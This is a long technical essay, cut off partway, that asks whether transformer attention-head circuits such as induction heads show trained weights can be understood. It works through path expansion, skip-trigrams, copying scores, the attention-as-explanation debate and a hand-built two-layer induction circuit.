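# Do attention-head circuits show that transformer weights can be understood?

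## What is being claimed, and how an attention head works

An induction head is a small part of a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It continues repeated text. If the words A B occurred earlier in a passage and A has just appeared again, the head attends to the earlier B and raises the probability that B comes next. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues described induction heads in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), where they used the numbers inside a small trained model to work out how two heads combine to produce this behaviour.

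A language model's weights are numbers that a training process adjusts until the model predicts text well. Developers design that process but do not set the weights by hand. As Sharkey, Batson and colleagues observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), developers do not need to understand the mechanisms that training produces, and in almost all cases they do not. This is why many people consider trained weights opaque. The induction head and the handful of similar findings look like counterexamples, but whether they are depends on what "opaque" means and on how large a conclusion someone wants to draw from them.

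### Three claims

The most modest claim is the existence claim, that some trained weights implement a mechanism people can state and check. One good case establishes it, however small the model, because the opposing view is that weights can never be understood this way. Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering as breaking a network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. They count a network as understood only when knowledge of its mechanisms lets people predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal. For a circuit, a good case therefore needs a derivation from the weights, followed by predictions that could have failed.

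The recurrence claim is that the same mechanism also appears on other inputs and in other, larger models. No single case can support this, however thorough. It takes a survey of many models and some reason to think that the mechanism recurs, not just the behaviour. Showing that the mechanism recurs is difficult because weights are much harder to analyse in large models. For this reason, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), who studied 34 transformers in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined an induction head by what it does on repeated random text. They proposed that induction heads account for most of in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for the smallest and simplest models, but medium and correlational for large ones.

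The coverage claim is that circuits can explain most of what a model does. Evidence for it must include the share of the weights, or of the model's predictive performance, that known circuits account for. It must also include the behaviours for which people looked for a circuit and found none. A list of successes, even a long one, doesn't show how much of the model remains unexplained.

Whether circuits recur across models and how much of a model they explain are separate questions. Induction heads might exist in every large model and account for very little of what each one does. Or every model might be fully explicable, but through mechanisms found in no other model. Readers can easily confuse these claims in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on image-recognition networks. *Zoom In* reports that one can "literally read meaningful algorithms off of the weights",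 which is a claim about existence. It also conjectures that analogous circuits form across models and tasks, which is about recurrence. Its statement that the work had only scratched the surface of a single vision model is about coverage, so it is consistent with the other two.

### What "opaque" can mean

In the most radical sense of "opaque", a model's behaviour emerges from millions of small contributions, and no description much shorter than the full list of weights would capture it. Some researchers hold a view close to this. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) reports a proposal to describe a network by its architecture, training objective and learning algorithm, and to leave out specific computations because they simply emerge from these three. One worked-out circuit refutes the claim that all of a model is opaque in this sense, but not the claim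 that most of it is.

A mechanism might also exist that no one is able to find. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process essentially opaque to a person at a given time if that person, by nature, cannot know all of its relevant elements. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) quotes this definition. Someone who has found one circuit knows some of the elements but may still be unable to know all of them, so finding the induction head is compatible with essential opacity. It does rule out the idea that every mechanism is impossible to find.

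Finally, people may be able to find the mechanism and still not be able to hold it in mind. Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) makes this point about linear models, which multiply each input by a number and add up the results. They are the standard example of a transparent model, yet with enough inputs nobody can work through one. Elhage and colleagues found the same problem in a one-layer transformer, the simplest they studied. They could rewrite a head's effect on the next word as a table, but with a vocabulary of about 50,000 the table has some 2.5 billion entries. They judged that no algorithmic mystery remained, but that there was still far too much for anyone to keep in their head. A circuit partly addresses this difficulty because it is a summary short enough to state, though it can leave things out.

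Opacity in any of these senses is separate from reliability. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, argue that astronomers can rely on an opaque method when independent methods check its results. So whether circuits make a model understandable does not settle whether its outputs can be trusted.

### From text to prediction

Before a model can continue the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token in the vocabulary has an embedding, which is a vector, or list of numbers, learned in training. The vector may hold a few hundred numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

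The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each position. Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds its output to it. Apart from some rescaling, the final vector is therefore the sum of the embedding and every layer's output, which makes it much easier to trace a prediction back to particular parts of the model.

Layers come in blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. Attention layers are the only place where information passes from one position to another, and each contains several attention heads working side by side. A head has four grids of weights, or matrices. Multiplying a vector by a matrix gives a new vector in which every number is a weighted sum of the old ones. With its first three matrices the head computes:

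- a query, from the residual stream at the current position;
- a key, from the residual stream at each position so far, the current one included;
- a value, also from each of those positions.

The head then compares the query with every key by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. In the standard design, which Kadem and Zheng set out in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), it also divides by the square root of the list's length d, so the score for position j is

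s_j = (q · k_j) / √d

A function called softmax turns the scores into positive fractions that add up to one:

a_j = e^(s_j) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_n))

Suppose three positions have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their fractions are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the top score rises to 5, its fraction rises to about 0.98, so a head can come close to picking out a single position. These fractions are the attention pattern. The head multiplies each position's value by its fraction and adds the results together. It then multiplies the sum by its fourth matrix, the output matrix, and adds the product to the residual stream at the current position. Researchers call the queries and keys, which determine where the head attends, the QK circuit, and the values and outputs, which determine what it writes once it attends there, the OV circuit.

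An MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the residual stream by one matrix, passes each resulting number through a fixed curve that pushes most negative values close to zero, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result back to the stream. The curve makes the layer hard to study, because without it the two matrices could be combined into one that people could study as a table. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's weights. Elhage and colleagues had made much less progress on them and left them out of the small models they analysed.

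After the last block, one more matrix converts the final vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. In the example, an induction head at the second "cat" attends to "sat" and adds a vector that raises the logit of "sat".

The matrices and embeddings are weights, which stay the same for every text. Residual-stream vectors, queries, keys, values, attention patterns and logits are activations, which the model computes separately for each text. Strictly speaking, then, a finding about activations holds only for the texts tested. A finding about weights can apply to other texts too, to the extent that its derivation is sound.

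A circuit is a small set of model parts, and the connections between them, that researchers say carries out a computation they can name. Attention heads may not be the right parts to use. Sharkey and colleagues point to evidence that a single head can serve several unrelated functions. If so, the label "induction head" describes one job a head does, which may not be its only one.

### The dispute over attention patterns

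Before anyone had worked out circuits in transformers, many researchers treated the attention pattern itself as the explanation. A heatmap that shades the most-attended words darkest seems to show what a model relied on. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this in *Attention is not Explanation*. They mostly studied recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text in sequence and carries a running state along, with one attention layer on top. The tasks included judging film reviews and answering questions. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and changing the pattern should change the prediction.

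Attention agreed only weakly with the other measures, one of which was how far the output shifts when a word's input changes slightly. On film reviews, that measure's rank correlation with attention averaged 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and on newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball it was around 0.1. Jain and Wallace then kept the trained models as they were and swapped in other attention patterns. In one hostile review, the attention fell heavily on "waste". They constructed a pattern that favoured "was" instead, and the output stayed at 0.01, firmly negative. Randomly shuffling the pattern moved the output by a median of 0.006. There were exceptions. When a model had correctly found signs of diabetes in hospital notes, changing the pattern did change the prediction, probably because the diagnosis depended on a few telltale words.

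They suspected the recurrent part of the network. The state at each word already contains information from the surrounding words before the network applies attention, so attention to a position is not quite attention to the word there. In a simpler model without that mixing, the correlation on film reviews rose to about 0.65.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. Their main objection was that trained parameters compute an attention pattern, but Jain and Wallace had set the patterns by hand for each example, independently of those parameters, and had not produced a model that would generate such patterns by itself. A second explanation also does not make the first one false. An average film review in the data had 179 tokens and the output was one number, so many different weightings can be expected to give the same output.

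They backed this up with four tests. First, they fixed attention to be uniform and trained the models again. Performance barely changed on two news datasets (from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of them, where 1 is perfect), so those datasets could not settle the question. They also trained each model from eight random starting points to see how much attention patterns vary between runs. On the diabetes notes, patterns for negative cases already varied a good deal, so the divergence Jain and Wallace found there looks less impressive.

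The third test is the most informative. Wiegreffe and Pinter used the trained patterns as fixed guides for a simpler model that sees each word in isolation. On the diabetes notes this model scored 0.404 with uniform attention, 0.699 when it learned its own and 0.753 with the pattern from the full network. The trained patterns evidently carried real information about which words matter. Last, they trained whole models to match the original predictions while attending elsewhere. They succeeded, which is a point for Jain and Wallace, but the new patterns were less extreme and usually made poor guides, with a score of 0.503 on the diabetes notes. (On a similar dataset about anemia they did as well as the originals.)

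The two sides ended up closer than their papers' titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation, which makes sense to people, or a faithful one, which describes what the model actually did. They agreed that anyone looking to attention for the one true, faithful account should hesitate.

Neither team experimented on transformers, so their numbers do not carry over, but the objection about parameters still applies. An attention pattern is an activation, although the literature confusingly calls its entries "attention weights". It shows where a head attended on one text, but not what the head moved. Elhage and colleagues note that when nothing matches, heads often attend to a default token whose value vector is small, so heavy attention can have almost no effect.

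Work on current language models has found similar limits. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compares cases where a model obeyed an instruction not to use a certain word with cases where it used the word anyway. In the hardest cases, the forbidden word in the instruction received 0.012 of the attention when the model obeyed and 0.011 when it failed, and the words "Do not" received 0.006 either way. These figures are averages over many heads, and a few heads could still differ, but the averages don't show why the instruction failed.

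The induction head illustrates both sides of the dispute. The model predicts "sat" because the head attends to "sat", so the head's attention pattern is informative. But the head attends there only because a previous-token head in an earlier layer has already copied information about "cat" into the position of "sat". On any text, a heatmap of that earlier head shows only that it attends one token back, not what the copied information is for. Finding that out requires examining how the weights of the two heads combine.

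## Reading a single attention head from its weights

The simplest transformer with attention has one attention layer and no MLP layers. Elhage and colleagues trained models of this kind, typically with 12 heads, and tried to work out what each head does from its weights alone. Inspecting a head's four matrices separately doesn't reveal this, because their entries depend on an arbitrary choice of axes.

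### Why a raw matrix can't be read

Suppose the residual stream held only two numbers. Let the embedding of "cat" be (3, 4) and let one row of a head's key matrix be (2, 1). The head multiplies the matching entries and adds the products, so the result is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. If we rotate both vectors by 90 degrees, the embedding becomes (−4, 3), the row becomes (−1, 2), and the result is still 4 + 6 = 10. The head computes the same thing even though every weight is different.

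The same trick works at full size. Call the rotation R and its reverse Rᵀ, so that RᵀR changes nothing. Apply R to every matrix that writes to the residual stream (the embedding matrix W_E and each head's output matrix W_O). Apply Rᵀ to the input side of every matrix that reads from it (the query, key and value matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V, and W_U, which produces the logits). Wherever a reading matrix meets a writing matrix, the two rotations cancel:

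(W_K Rᵀ)(R W_E) = W_K W_E

MLP layers preserve this invariance under rotation. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the rotation cancels before the layer applies its nonlinear function, and the layer's second matrix restores it. Layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each layer, complicates the invariance because its original form also subtracts the average of the vector's entries, which singles out one direction. Engineers can absorb the subtraction into neighbouring matrices, and many newer models leave it out. *ARO* (2026) describes the invariance as exact for such models. *QuaRot* (2024) uses the invariance to make trained language models easier to store at low precision by rotating their weights.

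The axes a model ends up with after training also seem to be more or less random. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small open language model, each trained from a different random start. The rotation that best lined up one copy's residual stream with another's was within 0.1% of the size expected of a random rotation. McCann also used sparse autoencoders, small extra networks that break activations down into recurring features. An autoencoder fitted to one copy did worse on another copy than guessing the average, but after the rotation it did nearly as well as on the copy it was fitted to. These are small models, and McCann leaves open whether the result holds for the largest ones.

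Rotating an attention head's queries and keys together leaves every attention score unchanged, so W_Q and W_K can't be interpreted separately. The same is true of W_V and W_O.

### Tables that run from token to token

The way out is to keep multiplying matrices until both ends are tokens, because tokens have fixed labels that no rotation can touch. Write t_j for a list with one slot per vocabulary entry, holding a 1 in the slot of the token at position j and a 0 everywhere else. Multiplying W_E by t_j then picks out that token's embedding. In a one-layer model the head's query at position i is W_Q W_E t_i and its key at position j is W_K W_E t_j, so the score between them, leaving aside the division by √d, is

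s_ij = t_iᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E) t_j, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

The part in brackets is a table with a row for every possible current token and a column for every possible earlier token. Each entry is the head's score for attending from that current token to that earlier one.

The head's output can be read the same way. With W_OV = W_O W_V, the product W_U W_OV W_E is a table with a column for each token the head might attend to and a row for each token that might come next. Each entry is the amount the head would add to the row token's logit if it attended only to the column token. Rotations cancel inside both products, so copies of a model that differ only by a rotation have identical tables.

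### The whole model, term by term

A one-layer model of this type contains very little besides these tables. At position i the residual stream starts as W_E t_i. Each head h then adds the embeddings of the tokens so far, each passed through its W_OV and multiplied by its attention fraction a_ij. Finally W_U turns the sum into logits:

logits_i = W_U ( W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j a^h_ij W^h_OV W_E t_j )

Multiplying out the bracket gives

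logits_i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j a^h_ij (W_U W^h_OV W_E) t_j

Elhage and colleagues call this step path expansion, because each term corresponds to one route from the input tokens to the logits. The term W_U W_E is the direct path, which skips the heads. It depends only on the current token, so it can only make certain tokens more likely after certain others, such as "Obama" after "Barack". A model with no layers would consist of this term alone and could at best learn how often each token follows any given token.

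The remaining terms are the heads, one for each. With a single layer no head can read another's output, so a model with 12 heads has exactly 13 terms. (Deeper models have many more, because heads can feed later heads.)

If one runs the model on a text, records the attention fractions and holds them fixed in a second run, the logits are a weighted sum over the tokens. The softmax that produces the fractions is the only more complicated step.

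The derivation leaves out layer normalisation, which changes the size of the terms from text to text, and the information about position that the models add to the queries and keys. A few heads rely mainly on position. One of them attends to the current token or the one before it, whatever those tokens are, and nobody could tell this from the token table alone.

### Skip-trigrams, and a fault they predict

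A head's two tables share the earlier token, so reading them together gives rules about three tokens. If one token occurred earlier and another is the current token, the head raises the logit of a third. Elhage and colleagues call such a rule a skip-trigram. In one they found, an earlier "Israel" and a current "K" raise the logit of "nes", as in Knesset, the name of Israel's parliament. Other skip-trigrams come from how text is split into tokens. The name "Ralph" is usually a single token when a space comes before it, but without the space it splits into "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" back to an earlier " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph".

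Splitting a three-token rule between two tables has a cost. The attention table involves the earlier token and the current one. The output table involves the earlier token and the next one. No part of the head takes in all three at once. Suppose a head has learned the phrases "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The current token "in" gives "keep" an attention fraction of 0.5, and so does "at". When the head attends to "keep", its output table adds 2 to the logit of "mind" and 2 to the logit of "bay". The gains are then:

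| Current token | Gain for "mind" | Gain for "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| in | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 |
| at | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 |

The head promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" exactly as strongly as the real phrases, "keep … at bay" and "keep … in mind". A gain of 1 makes a token about 2.7 times as likely relative to any token the head doesn't affect. Different weights in the same head wouldn't fix this, because whatever the head adds to "bay" after "at" it must also add after "in", in proportion to the attention. A model could prevent the error by using two heads, one for each phrase, or partly offset it through the direct path by making "bay" less likely after "in" in every text.

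This prediction about behaviour comes from the weights, and the odd output would be hard to explain on its own. Elhage and colleagues found such faults often in their expanded tables, though they admit to picking somewhat striking examples. They did not measure how much the faults reduce a model's accuracy, or whether larger models still have them. The prediction also covers only what one head adds, which other heads might cancel.

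Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, checked on a much larger scale whether output tables match what heads write. They computed the tables for every head in six language models, the largest with 70 billion weights. For each of 20 relations, such as country to capital, they scored a head by the share of known pairs, like England and London, for which its table put the right answer near the top. They then ran the models on short prompts ("This is a document about England") and scored each head's actual output the same way.

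In Llama-3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, the two scores had a correlation across heads of 0.95 for copying names, 0.85 for capitals and about 0.75 for copying in general. This agreement is closer than the derivation guarantees, because beyond the first layer heads no longer read plain embeddings and the table is only an approximation. The correlation was much lower for some other relations. For mapping a word to its last letter, it was 0.67 when the researchers forced each head to attend only to the word itself, and 0.36 when the head attended freely. An output table can't show where a head will attend, and Elhelo and Geva did not analyze the weights that determine this. Their method was also less informative in early layers, where heads may be preparing information for later layers that doesn't translate directly into next tokens.

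### A test for copying

With tables this large, a summary number would be useful. The behaviour Elhage and colleagues most wanted to detect was copying, where attending to a token raises the logit of that same token. They turned to eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a table M is a combination of tokens v that M only stretches or shrinks:

M v = λ v

The stretching factor λ is the eigenvalue. If M is a head's output table and λ is positive, the tokens in that combination raise their own logits as a group. The group might be all plural words, or several spellings of one word. One can boil all the eigenvalues down to a single ratio, which Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, writes as

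Σ λ / Σ |λ|

The ratio is 1 if every eigenvalue is positive and −1 if every one is negative. Random tables tend to have ratios near 0 because their positive and negative eigenvalues balance. The calculation takes little compute. All the information passes through a head's value vector, which held 64 numbers in most of these models, so the full table can be replaced by a 64-by-64 matrix with the same nonzero eigenvalues.

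By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were clearly copying, and reading the largest table entries by hand led to the same conclusion. Most of the attention in a one-layer model seems to follow a crude rule that a word is likely to appear again, wherever it would fit, once it has appeared.

A head can have a high ratio even if some tokens don't copy themselves. Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, P and Q. Attending to P adds 6 to the logit of P and 3 to that of Q. Attending to Q subtracts 4 from the logit of P and 1 from that of Q. The eigenvalues of this table are 2 and 3, so the ratio is 1, its maximum, but Q makes itself less likely. Positive eigenvalues guarantee copying only on average, because their sum equals the sum of the tokens' effects on themselves (here 6 − 1 = 5). Elhage and colleagues knew about such cases. They treated a high ratio as strong evidence of copying,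 because random tables rarely have one, but not as proof.

"Copying" is also loosely defined. In slightly larger models, researchers saw heads that copy gender, number or tense from nearby words rather than individual tokens, which helps with pronouns and verb endings. A head with a middling eigenvalue ratio can also still have a clear job. Adhikari trained a one-layer model with two heads to read two names, one of them repeated, and to output the other. One head copied names. The other had a mixture of eigenvalues, half of them positive and half with a negative part, and its output mostly favoured the correct name over the repeated one. The ratio averages out such a mixture, so it is better for finding copying heads than for showing that other heads have no clear job.

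### What a list of skip-trigrams leaves out

A head's attention fractions must add up to one, so more attention to one token means less to the others. A list of separate three-token rules, or skip-trigrams, cannot represent this dependence. Elhage and colleagues described their one-layer models as the direct path plus a collection of skip-trigrams that one can read off the weights, which is therefore wrong if taken literally. They mention the dependence in a footnote but give it little emphasis.

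A token can change a head's output by drawing attention away from another token. In a made-up example, the current token is "speaks", and full attention to "Toronto" would add 4 to the logit of "English". "Toronto" has a score of 2, and the start-of-text token, which the head attends to by default, has a score of 0. "Toronto" then gets 0.88 of the attention, which adds 3.5 to the logit. If "Montreal" also appears earlier in the text, with a score of 5, the fraction for "Toronto" falls to 0.05 and the increase to 0.2. This happens even if the output table has a zero for "Montreal" and "English", so looking up that pair alone would wrongly suggest that "Montreal" has no effect.

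One-layer models can also do things that no list of skip-trigrams can. Suppose a model must answer "yes" after "red cup is" and "blue hat is", and "no" after "red hat is" and "blue cup is". Skip-trigrams can only add up a contribution from each word. Let r, b, c and h be the amounts by which "red", "blue", "cup" and "hat" favour "yes" over "no", and let m be the amount from "is". The "yes" cases require r + c + m and b + h + m to be positive, and the "no" cases require r + h + m and b + c + m to be negative. But each pair adds up to r + b + c + h + 2m, which can't be both positive and negative. Two attention heads can do the task. One attends to "blue" when it is present and writes nothing. Otherwise, it attends to the second word and favours "yes" for "cup" and "no" for "hat". The other head attends to "red" when it is present and writes nothing. Otherwise, it favours "yes" for "hat" and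 "no" for "cup".

Skip-trigrams can still be defended as the right units if we treat them as competing with each other. The attention table contains all the scores, so anyone can work out which rule wins on a given text, and the example above uses only information in the tables. This defense seems right to me about the mechanism, but it gives up the idea that each entry has a meaning by itself.

Which rules compete in practice also depends on which tokens appear together, and the weights do not contain that information. A head that promotes related nouns in news stories might have no effect in computer code because it attends to programming keywords and writes nothing. Someone reading its noun rules would not predict this without knowing what code looks like.

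A full table of scores may still be useful because it covers any combination of tokens, including ones that never occurred in training. An explanation that covers only ordinary text may fail on unusual text, which is often where people most want a prediction.

In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) studied how often competition matters in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer OpenAI model from 2019. They used sparse autoencoders to split each head's output into features, then tried to predict from rules when each feature would be active. Around 100 skip-trigram-like rules each were enough to describe most features well, though results were worse in higher layers. The test was fairly easy, because the rules only had to distinguish a feature's 100 strongest examples from 100 random ones where it was inactive.

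Friedman and colleagues also found rules in more than a quarter of first-layer features that they call absence rules. For example, one feature responds to the end of a web address, but the word "twitter" in the text draws attention away and weakens the response. To check that such distractors caused the weakening, they inserted one to four copies of the distracting word at the start of a text. The response fell further with each copy. Between 5% and 25% of the texts that matched a rule also contained a distractor, so a plain list of skip-trigrams approximates this model decently but is regularly wrong.

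### How far this counts as understanding

Elhage and colleagues considered whether they now fully understood one-layer models. They judged that the models held no algorithmic mystery but contained too much to keep in mind, and they compared their understanding to the kind one has of a huge linear regression or a large database.

A one-layer attention-only transformer with 12 heads, a residual stream of 768 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,000 has roughly 80 million weights. Expanding it gives 25 tables (two per head and one for the direct path) of about 2.5 billion entries each. That is more than 60 billion numbers, some 800 times as many as the original weights. But each number in the tables belongs to a pair of words rather than a pair of arbitrary axes.

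The claim that there is "no algorithmic mystery" needs qualification. The program that runs a transformer is public and short, so in one sense there never was a mystery. The expansion also shows what the trained weights are for, but its labels are less informative than they look. A score has no fixed effect, because tokens compete for attention. Elhage and colleagues add that scores in different rows of the attention table aren't comparable, and that an entry may be zero only because another head already does the job. Several heads can also share a task. In the small language model that *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) analyzes, all but one of the heads in one layer seem at least weakly involved in attending to the previous token.

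Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found a way to quantify understanding of a model. They trained 151 models, each with one layer and one head, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The tables showed a simple mechanism in which the head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies whatever it attends to. This was true of all 151 models, except that copying was sometimes unreliable for the very smallest numbers, which rarely matters because they are rarely the largest of four.

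They then asked how much accuracy they could prove using this explanation. Running a model on all 16.8 million possible inputs shows that it is right 99.92% of the time on average, but this requires no understanding of how it works. A proof that splits the model into its attention table, output table and direct path needs about four million times less computation and guarantees 95%. Shorter proofs that replace more of the checking with the simple explanation guarantee 70% at best. The missing accuracy comes from small irregularities in the weights that the explanation doesn't cover. These barely affect the model's actual accuracy, but a proof must allow for the worst case, in which their effects all add up. So even for a one-head model whose mechanism can be described in a sentence, that description explains more of the model's behaviour than it can be used to prove.

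## Working out a two-head circuit: the induction head

Unlike the copying heads of a one-layer model, an induction head depends on information about which token preceded which. No single embedding holds that information, so a head in an earlier layer has to supply it.

### How one head changes another head's keys

In the text A B C A, the current token is the second A, and B matters because an A came just before it. B's embedding is the same in every text, so it can't carry this information. If the first layer contains a previous-token head, p, which always attends one position back, then at B it attends to the first A, passes A's embedding through its OV circuit and adds the result to the residual stream. The stream at B then contains B's own embedding and a record of the token before it.

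If we ignore the other first-layer heads, and assume that p puts all its attention on the previous token, the stream at position j is

x_j = W_E t_j + W^p_OV W_E t_{j−1}

A second-layer head h computes its queries and keys from sums like this one. Its score for attending from position i to position j is x_iᵀ W^h_QK x_j, and multiplying out the two sums gives four terms. The important one compares the current token with the predecessor of the token at j:

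t_iᵀ M t_{j−1}, where M = W_Eᵀ W^h_QK W^p_OV W_E

Like a one-layer head's tables, M has an entry for each pair of tokens. If the large entries are on the diagonal, which pairs each token with itself, the head attends to any position whose preceding token matches the current one. In the sequence A B C A, the head attends from the second A to B. If the head's output table also copies the attended token, attending to B raises the logit of B.

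Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the earlier head's output changes the later head's keys. In Q-composition it changes the queries instead, so the current token's predecessor affects where the later head attends. Of the score's remaining terms, one compares the two tokens directly, one is a Q-composition term, and one involves both kinds of composition and compares the two tokens' predecessors.

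An earlier head can also change what a later head moves, which is called V-composition. The two heads then behave like one extra head, whose OV matrix is the product of the two OV matrices and whose attention pattern is the product of the two patterns. For example, two previous-token heads in a row move information two positions. K-composition changes the scores that go into the softmax, so it doesn't reduce to a single head like this and allows attention patterns that no first-layer head could produce.

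### Why one layer is not enough

An induction head should promote B after the text A B D C A, and C after the text D B A C A. In both texts, B is second, C is fourth and the final token is A. In a one-layer model, the attention score for a position depends only on the current token, the token at that position and where the two are. B's score is therefore the same in both texts, and so is C's. The head has to divide its attention between B and C in the same proportion each time, although the right answer is different.

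One layer can roughly mimic induction in what Elhage and colleagues describe as a very special case, when one token contains both halves of the pattern, as " Ralph" does. Heads can then complete the word when it appears split.

A large enough one-layer model could also use workarounds on short texts. In *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved a lower bound on how large the model must be as the text gets longer. Their proof uses a text of k pairs, each a marker followed by a bit (0 or 1), with a question mark at the end. One marker is also a question mark, and the rest are zeros. The correct continuation is the bit that follows the question-mark marker.

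In a one-layer model, the keys and values at the bits are the same wherever the marker is. Together, the bits therefore contribute a fixed summary to each head, consisting of one averaged vector and one number for their total weight. Moving the marker changes only what the other tokens contribute. The model must be able to recover any of the k bits from these summaries, so together the summaries must store all k. The product of the number of heads, the vector size and the bits of precision per number must therefore grow at least in proportion to the length of the text. A two-layer transformer can do the task with a fixed number of heads, a fixed vector size and precision that grows only with the logarithm of the length.

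The proof allows any processing of each position before and after the attention layer, so adding an MLP layer at the end would not help. But the proof shows only how the required model size grows with the length of the text, so it doesn't rule out induction in the small models that Elhage and colleagues trained. Twelve heads with 64 numbers each, at 16 bits per number, can hold about 12,000 bits, while a text of 2,048 tokens contains only about 1,000 bits in this test.

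For models of ordinary size, the evidence comes from training them. In *Birth of a Transformer* (2023), Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues generated strings of letters using letter-pair frequencies from Shakespeare, except after a few trigger letters. Within one string, each trigger was always followed by the same randomly chosen letter. A model can predict that letter only by looking at what followed the trigger earlier in the string. Two-layer models predicted it with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same in every string and 95% when they varied. One-layer models reached about 55%. Olsson and colleagues report no induction heads in one-layer models.

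*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that a two-layer transformer can match on any fixed number of preceding tokens, not just one.

### A circuit with weights set by hand

The mechanism is simple enough to build without training. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2024) gives weights that implement it, and a simplified version works for a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C. At each position, the residual stream has nine numbers, divided into three slots of three. The first slot holds the token at that position, as a 1 in the place for A, B or C and zeros elsewhere. The second is for the previous token, and the third is for the output.

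The first-layer head attends one position back and copies the first slot there into the second slot here. The second-layer head uses the first slot as its query and the second slot as its key, and multiplies their product by a match strength of 5. A position therefore scores 5 if its predecessor is the same as the current token, and 0 otherwise. On A B C A, the final A produces these values:

| Position | Token | Predecessor | Score | Attention |
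|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | B | A | 5 | 0.98 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.007 |

The softmax turns the score of 5 into e⁵ = 148.4 and each 0 into 1, so B receives 148.4/151.4 = 0.98 of the attention. With a match strength of 2, B would receive 7.4/10.4 = 0.71. (The example leaves the first position's second slot empty. In a real model, a head at the first position could attend only to that position, which is one reason to begin texts with a special start token.)

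The head then copies the attended tokens into the third slot, and the last matrix turns that slot into logits. If this matrix multiplies by 4, B has a probability of 0.96 at match strength 5 and 0.83 at match strength 2. Even with perfect matching, a weak output matrix would leave the prediction uncertain.

A match strength that works on four tokens may be too low for longer texts, because every non-matching position adds 1 to the denominator. In a text of 1,000 tokens with one match, a strength of 5 puts only 0.13 of the attention on the right token. Raising that to 0.98 takes a strength of about 10.8. The strength has to rise with the logarithm of the length to keep the attention constant, so a head with fixed weights puts less attention on the right token as texts grow.

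In the sequence A B A C A, both B and C follow A, so both score 5 and each receives 148.4/299.8 = 0.495 of the attention. If B had followed A twice and C once, the two Bs together would get about two thirds of the attention. The attention each token receives is therefore roughly proportional to how often it has followed A so far.

Edelman and colleagues found this behaviour in trained models. They generated each training sequence from its own random table of transition probabilities between two or three symbols, so the best strategy was to count transitions within the sequence. Their two-layer models learned to attend to all the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, and their predictions were close to the best possible.

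Sanford and colleagues define the task differently, as outputting the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. The hand-set circuit would get this right only if its attention also favoured later positions. A trained language model may contain several versions of the induction head. Saanum and Schulz (2025, *Not all induction heads are created equal*) found that in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, one head favoured the latest match, another favoured the first, and a third divided its attention about equally among the matches.

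The circuit doesn't need neat slots, which trained weights lack. Bietti and colleagues wrote down an equivalent circuit for random vectors, which are nearly perpendicular to each other when they have many dimensions. This lets a matrix store a list of vector pairs, so that multiplying it by the first vector of a pair gives the second. In the first layer, for example, the pairs link each position to the one before it.

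They trained a simplified two-layer model, with several matrices frozen at random values, and tested whether each trained matrix returned the partner their construction predicted. When they trained the induction circuit alone, the matrices learned the predicted pairs and accuracy became nearly perfect. When they also trained a layer that handles ordinary letter frequencies, the weights later drifted somewhat from the prediction, perhaps because the computation had become split between the circuit and that layer.

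They also found that such a circuit can be less general than it appears. When the trigger letters were the same in every training string, the second head responded only to those letters, but when the triggers varied, it responded to any repeated letter. Both versions are induction heads on the training data, but the one trained on fixed triggers has a matching table with entries for only a few tokens.

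### Composition scores, and a published correction

In a hand-set circuit we know which heads are connected. In a trained model, someone has to find out. Elhage and colleagues took one two-layer model without MLP layers and calculated, for every pair of heads, how strongly the later head reads what the earlier one writes. Their score for K-composition is

‖W^h_QK W^p_OV‖ / ( ‖W^h_QK‖ ‖W^p_OV‖ )

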